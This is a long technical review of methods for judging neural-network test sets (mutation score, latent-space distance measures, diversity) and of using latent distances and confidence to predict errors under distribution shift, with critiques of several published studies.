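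Testers can make mutants of a neural network by damaging the trained network directly, for instance by shuffling some of its weights. They can also plant a fault in the training data or training program and train a new network, which is more realistic but much slower. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on LeNet-5 and handwritten digits, where direct damage took less than 49 minutes and retraining took over 123 hours.

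Researchers also compute the mutation score in several ways. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues give an example with four images, of a 3, a 5, another 3 and a 7, all of which the original network classifies correctly. One mutant gets the first two wrong, and another gets all four wrong. The same test set then has three different scores:

- The share of mutants that at least one image exposes is 2/2 = 1.
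- With ten classes and two mutants, there are 20 pairs of a class and a mutant. The images expose 5 of these, a score of 0.25.
- The average share of images on which a mutant disagrees with the original is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75.

Vekariya and colleagues use the last of these but keep a separate value for each mutant. It needs no labels, because it only compares the predictions of two networks. Replacing it with LSCD would avoid training mutants, but would require labelling the test set if it had no labels yet.

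### The LSCD experiment

Vekariya and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on MNIST. For SVHN and for GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, they used spatial transformer networks, which learn to shift, scale or rotate an image before classifying it. They then made difficult test images by coverage-guided fuzzing:

1. Start with images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Apply a change such as fog, rain, blur or altered contrast.
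3. If the new image raises a chosen measure of neuron coverage, keep it in the queue for further changes.
4. If the network misclassifies the new image, save it as a corner case.

They did this with three measures of neuron coverage for each dataset and collected 126,000 corner cases in total. The table gives the range across the three measures.

| Dataset | Accuracy, test set / corner cases | DSC, test set / corner cases | LSCD, test set / corner cases |
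|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.60% / 3.0–3.9% | 0.43 / 0.57–0.61 | 25.27 / 57.2–57.8 |
| SVHN | 92.83% / 9.5–9.8% | 0.62 / 0.49–0.53 | 6.14 / 10.7 |
| GTSRB | 99.71% / 1.3–1.6% | 0.58 / 0.77–0.80 | 55.71 / 186.7–189.1 |

LSCD was higher for the corner cases on all three datasets, but DSC was lower for them on SVHN. Vekariya and colleagues suspect that outliers in the training data distorted DSC there. The choice of neuron coverage measure barely affected LSCD.

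Next, they trained 129 mutants covering 15 kinds of fault, including unsuitable learning rates, missing or mislabelled training images and the wrong activation function. They computed accuracy, DSC, LSCD and mutation score for each mutant, then correlated these values across each dataset's mutants.

| Pair of measures | MNIST (40 mutants) | SVHN (42) | GTSRB (47) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSCD and mutation score | 0.771 | 0.878 | 0.975 | 0.874 |
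| DSC and mutation score | 0.574 | 0.020 | 0.159 | 0.251 |
| Accuracy and mutation score | −0.942 | −0.929 | −0.992 | −0.954 |
| Accuracy and LSCD | −0.786 | −0.825 | −0.978 | −0.863 |

Vekariya and colleagues conclude that LSCD is a better substitute for mutation score than DSC, and LSCD was also about 36 times as fast to compute. But accuracy tracked mutation score more closely than LSCD did on every dataset, and it is simpler to compute because it needs no distances.

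The paper's p-values can't be right. It reports 0.00 for the correlation of 0.020, though a correlation that small over 42 mutants would have a p-value of about 0.9. It also reports 0.03 for the correlation of 0.975, whose p-value should be far below one in a billion. The correlations themselves may still be correct.

### Why accuracy tracks the mutation score

Much of the match between accuracy and mutation score follows from simple arithmetic. The original traffic-sign network classifies 99.71% of the test images correctly. If a mutant classifies 90% correctly, the two networks must disagree on at least 9.71% of the images, the difference between their accuracies. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is at most 0.29% + 10% = 10.29% of the images. The mutation score, which is the share of images on which they disagree, is therefore close to the mutant's error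 rate, whatever the quality of the test set.

LSCD also depends on the error rate. If e is the share of a class's test images that a network misclassifies, then

LSCD_i = (1 − e) · d_correct + e · d_wrong,

where d_correct and d_wrong are the average distances of the correctly classified and misclassified images from the class centroid. Suppose these are 25 and 57, roughly the MNIST values for test images and corner cases. LSCD is then 25.3 with 1% errors, 28.2 with 10% and 34.6 with 30%. It rises steadily although neither distance has changed.

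To find out whether LSCD adds anything, we can ask whether it still correlates with mutation score among mutants of equal accuracy. Partial correlation estimates this. With r_LM for the correlation between LSCD and mutation score, r_LA for LSCD and accuracy, and r_MA for mutation score and accuracy, it is

(r_LM − r_LA · r_MA) / √((1 − r_LA²)(1 − r_MA²)).

Vekariya and colleagues don't report partial correlations, but their published figures are enough to calculate them.

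| Dataset | LSCD and mutation score, accuracy fixed | Accuracy and mutation score, LSCD fixed | Variation in mutation score explained by accuracy | Explained by accuracy and LSCD together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.15 | −0.85 | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| SVHN | 0.53 | −0.76 | 86.3% | 90.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.18 | −0.83 | 98.4% | 98.5% |

On MNIST and GTSRB, LSCD adds almost nothing, and with so few mutants its partial correlations could easily be due to chance. The partial correlation of 0.53 on SVHN is probably not due to chance if we can treat the mutants as independent. The original SVHN network makes more errors, so accuracy restricts the mutation score less. For a mutant that is 85% accurate, the score could be anywhere between 7.8% and 22.2%. LSCD may help to predict where in that range the score falls, but it explains only about four percentage points more of the variation.

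LSCD's lead over DSC is probably partly due to labels too, since DSC uses only the predicted classes. Vekariya and colleagues could have checked this by computing LSCD with the centroid of the predicted class. If its correlation with mutation score had then dropped sharply, the labels would account for most of LSCD's advantage.

### Comparing networks instead of test sets

A more basic problem is that the correlations are across mutants, not across test sets. Mutants that disagree more with the original network also tend to place images further from their class centres, but knowing this doesn't help a tester, who usually has one network and wants to choose between test sets. LSCD could correlate strongly with mutation score even on a nearly useless test set of ten digits, each copied a thousand times, because badly damaged mutants would misclassify more of these digits and place them further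 from their class centres.

The paper also does not make clear whether the correlations use the ordinary test images, the corner cases or both. They are unlikely to come from the corner cases alone, because the original network gets nearly all of those wrong. A mutant that gets one right therefore usually disagrees with the original, so high accuracy would tend to go with a high mutation score. If the researchers pooled both kinds of image, the large difference between them could have produced much of the correlation.

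The study does compare the corner cases with the ordinary test images, but it selected the corner cases because the network misclassified them. This alone would put them farther from their true class centres, because a misclassified image must lie across a decision boundary from a well-placed centroid. A fair comparison would need a control group of images with equally strong fog or blur that the network still classified correctly. If the LSCD of these images were also high, LSCD would be measuring more than the errors.

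Vekariya and colleagues checked the corner cases with SelfOracle, the automatic validator that missed most of the invalid images in Riccio and Tonella's study. It accepted 99.56% of the corner cases on average, but they had set a very lenient threshold, which would reject only about one in 10,000 ordinary images. SelfOracle also doesn't check whether the original label is still correct, so some corner cases may be images that no person could classify.

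Even if all the corner cases are valid, they aren't necessarily a better test set. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* criticises a similar assumption in research on another coverage measure, that a set of adversarial images should score higher than an ordinary test set. Such a set may expose many faults while leaving typical inputs untested. The paper recommends comparing measures on real or planted faults, without deciding in advance which test set is better.

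### What LSCD could still add

Vekariya and colleagues also suggest using LSCD class by class, to find classes that need more training or protection against bias. This is probably their best argument for using it alongside accuracy. The GTSRB network made only about 37 errors on 12,631 test images, so at least six of the 43 classes had no errors at all. Those classes all have perfect accuracy, but they can still be ranked by distance. For example, the network might classify every stop sign and yield sign correctly, even though the test images of stop signs lie 1.6 times as far from their centroid as the training images do, while the yield signs lie at the usual distance. The developers might then collect more photographs of stop signs.

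This would be useful if the classes with large distances were the first to fail in fog or with a new camera. The study doesn't test that. Average confidence can also rank classes that have no errors, so LSCD would have to predict failures better than confidence does.

They could also reply that accuracy and LSCD are meant to be used together, and that 99% accuracy is more convincing on a test set with a high LSCD because the network has succeeded on less familiar inputs. This is reasonable, but none of their test sets had both high accuracy and high LSCD. The ordinary sets had high accuracy and low LSCD, while the corner cases had low accuracy and high LSCD.

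*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* contains some evidence that test sets can differ in ways that accuracy doesn't capture. Its experiment used adversarial perturbations to alter CIFAR-10 test images without changing the network's predictions, so accuracy was the same on both sets. The original images exposed 44 of 101 mutants, and the altered ones exposed 46. The paper attributes the difference to the altered images being closer to decision boundaries. But two mutants is a very small difference, and the experiment didn't measure LSCD.

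A better experiment would keep the network fixed and draw several hundred test sets of the same size and accuracy but with different LSCD values. Researchers could then check whether the sets with higher LSCD exposed more planted faults. They should repeat the analysis with average confidence in place of LSCD, and report d_correct separately from accuracy, since it is the part of LSCD that errors don't affect directly. If d_correct predicted fault detection better than confidence did, testers would have a good reason to measure it.

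### Counting distinct faults

The error count can be misleading, because many errors may have the same cause. A developer may learn less from a hundred misclassified 4s that all look like 9s than from ten errors of different kinds. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, therefore grouped similar errors and treated each group as one fault. They described each misclassified image by its true and predicted classes and by features from VGG-16, a network pretrained on ImageNet. A clustering algorithm then found between 85 and 187 groups for each tested network.

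To check that the groups were meaningful, they took each of the ten largest in turn, added 85% of its images to the training data, and retrained two networks. For the first network, accuracy on the rest of the group rose from zero to 67% on average, compared with 28% on the other groups. For the second, the figures were 69% and 30%. The groups therefore seem to correspond to partly separate problems, though retraining on one also helped with others.

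Aghababaeyan and colleagues then tested whether several measures could identify the test sets that contained more distinct faults. The most successful was geometric diversity. If each row of a matrix V holds the VGG-16 features of one image, the measure is

det(V · Vᵀ),

the squared volume of the shape that the feature vectors span. With two images and two features, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a square, and the measure is 1. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) almost coincide, and the measure is only 0.01. It requires neither labels nor access to the network under test.

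For each of six pairings of a network with a dataset, they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. This gave 30 settings, each with 60 test sets of the same size. The table shows how often each measure had a statistically significant positive correlation with the number of distinct faults.

| Measure | Settings with a significant positive correlation |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 of 30 |
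| Standard deviation of the VGG-16 features | 10 of 30 |
| Five measures of neuron coverage | 2 to 5 of 30 each |
| Surprise coverage based on density | 3 of 30 |
| DSC | 0 of 30 |

In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the overall share of misclassified images. Geometric diversity therefore seems to contain information about faults that accuracy doesn't. LSCD lacks this kind of evidence. However, Aghababaeyan and colleagues don't report how well diversity predicts faults among test sets with the same number of errors.

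The relationship is consistent but modest, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.39 in four of the six pairings. The comparison may favour geometric diversity, because both the diversity measure and the fault groups use VGG-16 features, while DSC uses the latent space of the tested network. However, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that test sets covering more clusters of ordinary images didn't contain more faults, which makes it less likely that the shared features alone explain the result. Defining the faults with a different network's features would be more convincing. The two MNIST networks were only 84.5% and 87.85% accurate, so the results may not apply to networks that rarely make errors.

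### Calibrating a measure for each network

A raw score doesn't tell a tester how many faults a test set is likely to find. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues address this with TEASMA, which learns the relationship from the network's own training data:

1. Group the network's errors on the training data into distinct faults, using the clustering method of Aghababaeyan and colleagues.
2. Draw many subsets of the training data, with 300 subsets of each size.
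3. For each subset, compute the chosen measure and the share of faults it contains.
4. Fit a curve that predicts this share from the measure.
5. Compute the measure for a new test set and use the curve to predict the share of faults it will find, with a 95% interval.

The new test set doesn't need labels, so a team can decide whether it is good enough before paying people to label it. But the method assumes that the test and training data have similar distributions.

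Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tried this on eight combinations of network and dataset, with ImageNet among the datasets. The typical prediction error was 9 percentage points with a mutation score, 17 with DSC and 18 with the input distribution coverage of Dola and colleagues. The error with DSC ranged from 6 points for LeNet-4 on Fashion-MNIST to 26 for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. A mutation score of 0.8 corresponded to 20% of the faults for one network and 80% for another, so calibration matters, and a fixed target for any of these measures would be unreliable.

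On the training subsets, DSC had a rank correlation of at least 0.99 with the share of faults. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues used subsets of different sizes, which could explain why this result seems to contradict the finding of no significant correlations in 30 settings. A larger subset tends to fill more DSC intervals and contain more faults, even if surprise is unrelated to errors.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely DSC intervals and each fault appears in one image in 1,000, independently of surprise. On average, a random set of n images will then fill a share 1 − 0.999ⁿ of the intervals and find the same share of the faults, which is 9.5% for 100 images, 63% for 1,000 and 99.3% for 5,000. DSC and the share of faults found would correlate almost perfectly across sets of different sizes but have no correlation among sets of the same size. Researchers therefore need to compare measures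 such as DSC with a prediction based only on the number of images. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues don't report one, so it is hard to tell how much the measures add to that prediction.

They also tried the mutation score that averages disagreement over images and mutants, and its correlation with the share of faults was below 0.1 for every network. Vekariya and colleagues used this score, averaged over mutants, to judge LSCD. The score may still be useful for comparing test sets of the same size, since an average doesn't necessarily grow with the test set, while the number of faults found does. But the low correlation weakens the case for using agreement with the score as evidence of fault detection. LSCD is also an average, so it can't be used to determine whether a test set is large enough.

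### Confidence as a baseline

Testers with many unlabelled images often want to rank them so they can label the most useful ones first. DSA can rank images, unlike LSCD, but so can simpler scores based on the network's output probabilities. One such score, DeepGini, is 1 − Σp², summed over the class probabilities p. It is 0.48 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and only about 0.02 for 0.99 and 0.01.

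Confidence is a strong baseline for finding errors. It did better than centroid distance in Gogulapati's comparison and better than DSA on MNIST in *DeepSample*. But it isn't always the best choice. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues describe a study by Ma and colleagues that compared DSA, DeepGini, an entropy-based score and random selection for choosing images to retrain on. No score was consistently best across different degrees of distribution shift.

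The images with the lowest confidence can also be very similar, so labelling all of them may expose the same fault repeatedly. DeepGD, a later method from Aghababaeyan and colleagues, selects a fixed number of images for both uncertainty and diversity. Latent features have a clearer role here because they help testers avoid near-duplicates, while confidence helps them find images the network may get wrong.

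### Running the measures side by side

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the LSCD experiment by late 2026. Test measures are difficult to compare, partly because their software is often missing, broken or hard to set up. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs many of them through a single interface. It includes neuron coverage, DSA and the density-based surprise score, input distribution coverage, DeepBoundary's boundary coverage, and mutation scores for both kinds of mutant. It also stores intermediate results, such as latent vectors and mutants, so testers don't have to recompute them for every test set.

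Kao and colleagues describe ADEPT but don't report which measure works best. It doesn't include LSCD, though users can add new measures. ADEPT already extracts latent vectors for DSA and accepts test labels, so LSCD should be fairly easy to add. Researchers could then compare it with the other measures on the same networks, test sets and planted faults. ADEPT currently supports only networks built with the Keras library.

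## Do latent distances predict errors on operational inputs?

Once a network is in use, its inputs arrive without labels, and its operators want to know which answers to trust. If the network makes most of its errors on inputs far from its training data, they could send those inputs to a person for checking and treat a rise in the average distance as a sign of falling accuracy.

On ordinary test images, latent distance has some connection with errors. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured the distance from each test image to the nearest training image in the last hidden layer. Accuracy fell as this distance grew, and the effect was stronger in the more accurate networks. The pattern failed only for some distance measures in a group of fully connected networks that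 did poorly on CIFAR-10.

Bonnasse-Gahot was responding to a debate about whether networks work only between their training examples or also beyond them. One side had defined "between" as inside the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points. After compressing the latent vectors to 16 numbers each, Bonnasse-Gahot found about half of the test images inside the hull. Whether an image was inside did not reliably predict whether the network classified it correctly, but its distance to the nearest training image was a much better predictor. However, all the test images came from the same source as the training images, and operational inputs may come from a different one.

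### Scoring an input by its nearest neighbours

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, built a detector of unfamiliar inputs from the same idea. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on the training inputs, take each latent vector from the last hidden layer and divide it by its length, so that every stored vector has length 1.
2. Do the same with the new input.
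3. Compute the distances from the new vector to all the stored ones and sort them.
4. Take the kth smallest distance as the score.
5. Flag the input if its score exceeds a threshold, set so that a chosen share of familiar inputs, such as 95%, pass.

Suppose the training vectors are (3, 4), (4, 3) and (0, 5). Scaled to length 1, they become (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). A new input at (8, 6) becomes (0.8, 0.6), so its distances to them are 0.28, 0 and 0.89. Its score is 0 for k = 1, 0.28 for k = 2 and 0.89 for k = 3. Before scaling, the input was 5 units from its nearest neighbour, (4, 3), but scaling removes this difference because the two vectors point in the same direction. The distance between two scaled vectors is √(2 − 2 cos θ), where θ is the angle between them, so the score depends only on angles.

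A larger k makes the score less sensitive to the stray training examples that can distort DSA. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. Unlike DSA, the score ignores the predicted class and the spacing between classes. Choosing the threshold requires no unfamiliar inputs.

With a ResNet-18 trained in the usual way on CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour distance wrongly accepted an average of 29% of images from five other datasets as familiar, compared with 38% for Mahalanobis distance and 58% for softmax confidence. The ranking varied by dataset. On house numbers, for example, Mahalanobis distance accepted only 9% and nearest-neighbour distance 28%.

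None of these foreign images belonged to a class that the network knew, so detecting an unfamiliar image was the same as detecting an error. When the classes stay the same, as with leaves photographed in a field, the network may classify an unfamiliar photograph correctly, so an unfamiliar image does not always mean an error. Li and colleagues point out that developers design networks to keep their predictions stable under such changes. A convolutional network, for instance, responds to an object in much the same way wherever it appears in the image. Li and colleagues also found that training a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs often made it generalise worse to images of known classes that differed from the training images.

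### Simulated and real radar images

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested whether nearest-neighbour distance could serve as a proxy for accuracy. They used radar images of ten types of military vehicle, from a collection that pairs each real image with a careful simulation. Real radar images are expensive to collect, so developers want to train on simulated ones.

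The researchers trained 50 ResNet-20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The training set had just 806 simulated images, to which they added fresh random noise throughout training. They chose the noise level by checking accuracy on real images, which ranged from 11% to 26% without noise and from 73% to 92% with very strong noise.

For the detector, they used noisy simulated images as the familiar data and set the threshold to flag 1% of them. They then examined four networks, chosen to cover the range of accuracy on real images from A (the least accurate) to D (the most accurate). The table gives results for k = 1 on 1,345 simulated images without the added noise and the 1,345 matching real images.

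| Network | Clean simulated images flagged | Accuracy on these, flagged / unflagged | Real images flagged | Accuracy on these, flagged / unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66.2% | 98.2% / 98.9% | 30.2% | 52.2% / 76.3% |
| B | 92.0% | 91.7% / 83.2% | 30.3% | 68.6% / 84.7% |
| C | 48.3% | 98.3% / 99.9% | 15.8% | 72.3% / 82.8% |
| D | 90.6% | 93.2% / 96.1% | 32.1% | 77.8% / 91.7% |

On the real images, a flag was a useful warning. Every network was 10 to 24 percentage points less accurate on the flagged images than on the others. But the detector missed many errors. It flagged 194 of the 417 real images that network A misclassified (47%), and only 23% of network C's errors.

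On the clean simulated images, the flags were nearly useless for predicting errors. Network A classified 98% of the flagged images correctly, and network B was more accurate on flagged images than on unflagged ones. The flag rates were also a misleading guide to which dataset was riskier, because the detector flagged far more clean simulated images than real ones for all four networks, although all four classified the simulated images more accurately.

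The clean images are unusual as unfamiliar inputs, because 806 of them are the originals from which the researchers made the noisy training images. The networks had learned to recognise these vehicles through heavy noise, so it isn't surprising that they still succeeded without it. But removing the noise moved the latent vectors a long way, and a monitor in real use could have the same problem, with large distances but no loss of accuracy, if a better sensor replaced a poor one.

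Rainey and colleagues also tested the detector on 114 real images taken from a much higher angle, which showed only two of the ten vehicle types. The detector flagged 82% to 96% of them. It flagged the most for network D, even though D was the most accurate on these images (81%). Network A classified only 26% correctly. As a check, they also tried photographs of household objects and images of pure noise, and the detector flagged every one. Using k = 10 or k = 100 didn't change the overall pattern.

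They conclude that this kind of detection is not a good proxy for a network's performance. That is right for comparisons between these datasets but too strong for the ordinary real images, where the network was more likely to be wrong on flagged images. They don't compare the flags with softmax confidence, so their results don't show whether distance helps predict errors once confidence is known.

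### Vulnerable code and its patches

Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) are more optimistic about distances in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*. They studied classifiers that predict whether C or C++ code contains a security vulnerability. Their data consisted of 8,065 pairs, each containing a vulnerable function and the same function after developers fixed it. The two versions often differ by only a few characters, such as an added check on the length of a list.

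The test set had 845 pairs in five groups. Two groups were familiar. Of the three unfamiliar groups, one had new kinds of fix, one came from software projects absent from training and one contained vulnerabilities that became public in 2024. The researchers trained two classifiers, CodeBERT (125 million parameters) and the language model Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion). Neither was good at the task. CodeBERT classified 61.4% of the test functions correctly and Qwen 62.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

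To measure distance, they whitened the latent vectors, which equalises their variation in all directions, and scored each function by the angle to its nearest training example. The best version used the third layer of CodeBERT before any training on vulnerabilities. It separated unfamiliar functions from familiar ones with a mean AUC of 0.739, compared with 0.710 for the best version without whitening. Larger neighbourhoods lowered the best AUC, which fell to 0.598 at k = 100. The researchers picked the best version by its results on these same test groups, so 0.739 is probably a little high.

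This AUC measures how well distance detects unfamiliar code, not errors. To study errors, Ievtushenko and colleagues sorted the test functions by distance into ten groups of 169. CodeBERT's accuracy fell from 83.4% in the nearest group to 47.9% in the farthest. Qwen's accuracy, grouped by distances taken from the original CodeBERT, fell from 68.0% to 53.9%.

The 35-point drop compares only the two extreme groups, which hold a fifth of the functions. Across all functions, distance ranked errors only weakly, with an AUC of 0.593 for CodeBERT and 0.556 for Qwen. An AUC of 0.593 means that a randomly chosen error lies farther from the training data than a randomly chosen correct answer 59% of the time. If reviewers checked the farthest 40% of functions by hand, they would find about 48% of CodeBERT's errors, compared with 40% if they picked the same number of functions at random.

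Qwen's average confidence barely changed with distance, going from about 0.81 in the nearest group to 0.78 in the farthest. Ievtushenko and colleagues argue from this that distance exposes errors that confidence misses, but the averages don't show how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose Qwen had a confidence of 0.87 in every correct answer and 0.67 in every wrong one. Its accuracy was 68.0% in the nearest group and 53.9% in the farthest, so its average confidence would still be 0.81 and 0.78, yet confidence would identify every error. Qwen's real confidence is surely not that good, but comparing it with distance requires an AUC for confidence on the same errors, which the researchers don't give.

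They also examined false alarms, where CodeBERT classifies a fixed function as vulnerable. They compared each fixed function's distance to vulnerable training examples with its distance to fixed ones. CodeBERT misclassified 9.4% of the tenth of functions that were relatively farthest from vulnerable examples, and 58.8% of the tenth that were relatively closest. The best score based on this comparison had an AUC of 0.636.

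This result doesn't show whether developers could use latent distance to tell false alarms from true ones. The analysis included only fixed functions, so every prediction of "vulnerable" was an error. A function close to vulnerable examples in the classifier's latent space is more likely to be predicted vulnerable, whether or not that is correct. For functions that really are vulnerable, the same closeness would tend to go with correct answers. To judge an alarm, developers would need to know whether false alarms lie farther from the vulnerable examples than true alarms do, but the researchers compared false alarms only with correctly cleared functions.

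### Ranking inputs, comparing datasets and comparing networks

The two studies mostly address different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. An operator may want to rank the inputs in one dataset by their risk of error, to predict which of two datasets a network will handle worse, or to predict which of two networks will do better on the same data. A distance that works for one of these tasks can fail at the others.

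The evidence that distance can rank inputs within one dataset by likelihood of error is mildly positive. Distance helped on Bonnasse-Gahot's ordinary test images and on the real radar images, but not on the clean simulated ones. The code results are harder to interpret because the ten distance groups mix familiar and unfamiliar functions. The nearest groups presumably contain mostly familiar code and the farthest mostly unfamiliar code, so some of the 35-point drop must reflect differences between the five test groups. Ievtushenko and colleagues don't report how well distance ranks errors within each test group.

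Mixing datasets can strengthen the connection between distance and error or remove it. In the code study, the unfamiliar groups lay farther away and were harder, so mixing helped. With the radar images, mixing hurt. On the clean simulated and real images combined, network A classified 83.8% of the flagged images correctly and 83.6% of the unflagged ones, so the 24-point difference on the real images alone disappears. Networks B and C were correct more often on the flagged images in the combined set than on the unflagged ones, and only D was correct less often (89.2% against 92.2%). Operational inputs usually come from several sources or conditions at once, so a distance that predicts errors within each of them may fail on the whole stream.

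Comparing datasets by distance worked poorly in both studies. The radar detector ranked the clean and real images in the wrong order for all four networks. In the code study, familiar code was closest, with an average distance of about 0.49, but distance did not correctly rank the unfamiliar groups by accuracy. The 2024 vulnerabilities were farthest away, at 0.705, and CodeBERT classified 57.4% of them correctly. Functions from new projects were closer, at about 0.65, but CodeBERT classified only 51.7% of them correctly.

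The kind of error also depended on the kind of shift. CodeBERT raised false alarms on 50.7% of the fixed functions from new projects, while on the 2024 code its main weakness was missing 45.5% of the real vulnerabilities. In the new projects, it correctly classified both versions of a function in only 18.9% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Since its accuracy was 51.7%, it must have given both versions the same answer in about two thirds of pairs. This suggests that it often failed to react to the fix, which is a simpler explanation than the one Ievtushenko and colleagues infer, that the model systematically misjudges the fixes. A distance from the training data can't reveal this failure, since both versions can be equally far away.

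Distance also failed to rank types of vulnerability by how accurately CodeBERT classified them. CodeBERT correctly classified 72.2% of functions for writes outside a block of memory but only 54.2% for uses of memory already released, although the average distances were almost the same, at 0.546 and 0.566. Detecting the second type requires following how a program uses memory over time, which a short extract may not show.

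For comparing networks, the radar study has the only direct evidence. Rainey and colleagues correlated the share of unflagged images with accuracy across all 50 networks:

| Images | Correlation at k = 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy simulated | −0.13 | 0.36 |
| Clean simulated | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Real, ordinary angle | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Real, high angle | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The only significant correlation, 0.36, corresponds to 13% of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy on the high-angle images ranged from 10.5% to 95.6%, although the networks had the same design and training data and all scored between 87.7% and 97.0% on the noisy simulated images. This is an extreme case of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, and distance did not show which networks would fail.

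One likely reason is that the detector sets a separate threshold for each network. If a network packs its familiar images tightly, its threshold is strict, so the detector may flag many new images even if the network classifies them well. The markers of Chou and colleagues are also used to compare networks, but they measure the shape of familiar classes instead of the distance to new inputs, so this result is not evidence for or against them.

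### Distance alongside confidence

Even where distance ranks errors, operators can already rank them by the network's confidence, which takes no extra computation. Gogulapati found that confidence ranked errors on CIFAR-10 better than distance from class centres did. Confidence alone, with an AUC of 0.923, also outperformed a formula fitted on 1,000 labelled images, which had an AUC of 0.881. The formula combined confidence, distance and entropy, a measure of how evenly the network spreads its probabilities over the classes.

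Gogulapati then asked how many answers a system could accept automatically while keeping the error rate among them below 5%. The method chose a cut-off using labelled images and kept it only if a cautious statistical bound on the error rate was below 5%. With 1,000 labelled images, entropy alone accepted 84.8% of the test images and the three-part combination accepted 80.6%. In both cases, about 2% of the accepted answers were wrong. With 250 labelled images, no cut-off for distance or the combination met the requirement. Both experiments used only ordinary test images, so distance might still add something after a shift. Nearest-neighbour distance might also do better than distance from a class centre, which Gogulapati chose for its simplicity.

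*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detection methods and found a weakness in distances under shift. One of the networks classified photographs of skin lesions, and the unfamiliar images had ink marks on the skin. Mahalanobis distance detected red ink, which resembles the colour of a lesion, much better than black ink, with an AUC 31.5% higher. Most methods did worse when the marks looked unlike the part of the image the network relies on, and the drop was larger for methods that use hidden layers than for those that use confidence.

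Anthony and colleagues trace this to the directions in which the training data vary a lot. Changes of colour mostly moved the latent vectors along these directions, where Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to movement. Whitening also does this, so it could hide some changes in images even though it improved the detection of unfamiliar code. Removing the directions most sensitive to colour reduced the problem for several methods, but developers can do this only if they know which changes to expect.

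### When a change in latent distribution implies a change in accuracy

A monitor can compare the distribution of new latent vectors with the old one instead of judging inputs one at a time. In *Learning to Test*, Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026) work out when such a comparison can justify a warning. They study physical systems such as power grids, where operators can observe new conditions but not the outcomes, and want to know whether the share of dangerous outcomes exceeds a tolerated limit. The same reasoning applies to a classifier if we treat a wrong answer as the dangerous outcome.

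Let R₀ be the distribution of latent vectors among inputs that the network classifies correctly, R₁ the distribution among those it gets wrong, and p the error rate. The distribution of all latent vectors is then

Q = (1 − p) · R₀ + p · R₁.

Zheng and colleagues assume that R₀ and R₁ stay the same in the new setting and only p changes. Under this assumption, the new latent vectors reveal the error rate without any new labels. For example, suppose that on old labelled data 10% of the correctly classified inputs lie beyond a certain distance from the training data, and 60% of the misclassified ones do. If 20% of the new inputs lie beyond it, then

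p = (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 20%.

This went badly wrong on the radar images. On the noisy simulated images, the detector flagged 1.4% of those that network A classified correctly and 6.4% of those it got wrong. If these percentages had stayed the same on the other images, the overall flag rate could not have exceeded 6.4%, whatever the network's accuracy. It was 30.2% on the real images and 66.2% on the clean simulated ones. For the clean images, the formula gives an error rate of about 1,300%, while the true rate was 1.6%.

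An impossible answer like this shows that the assumption is false without needing any labels, but a plausible answer doesn't confirm the assumption. If R₀ changed so that 20% of correctly classified inputs lay beyond the distance in the first example, the formula would still give 20% even if the network made no errors.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Zheng and colleagues prove that if enough new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones, two systems can agree on everything the operators have observed and still differ in safety. For example, a classifier's answers on the unfamiliar inputs could be all correct or all wrong. The inputs, latent vectors and old labels would be the same in both cases, so any test based on them would raise the alarm equally often. A test with a 10% chance of a false alarm when the answers are correct would therefore have only a 10% chance of detecting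 the problem when they are wrong.

### How much drift the comparison can tolerate

The assumption doesn't have to hold exactly. Let D be a suitable measure of the distance between two distributions, and let S₀ and S₁ be the new distributions for correct and wrong answers. Zheng and colleagues define the drift as

δ = (1 − p) · D(S₀, R₀) + p · D(S₁, R₁),

and show that it shifts the error rate inferred by the test by at most δ / D(R₀, R₁). In the example, we can use the difference in the share of inputs beyond the chosen distance as D, so D(R₀, R₁) is 0.5. Suppose the true error rate is still 20%, but 12% of the correctly classified inputs now lie beyond that distance instead of 10%. The drift is 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, so the estimate can be off by at most 3.2 points. The new share beyond the distance is 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 21.6%, and the formula gives an error rate of 23.2%.

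The bound shows why a good latent space for monitoring must separate right answers from wrong ones. If D(R₀, R₁) were 0.05 instead of 0.5, as it roughly is for network A on the noisy images, the same drift could shift the estimate by 32 points. Error rates close to the tolerated limit are the hardest to judge, since even a small drift can move the estimate across the limit.

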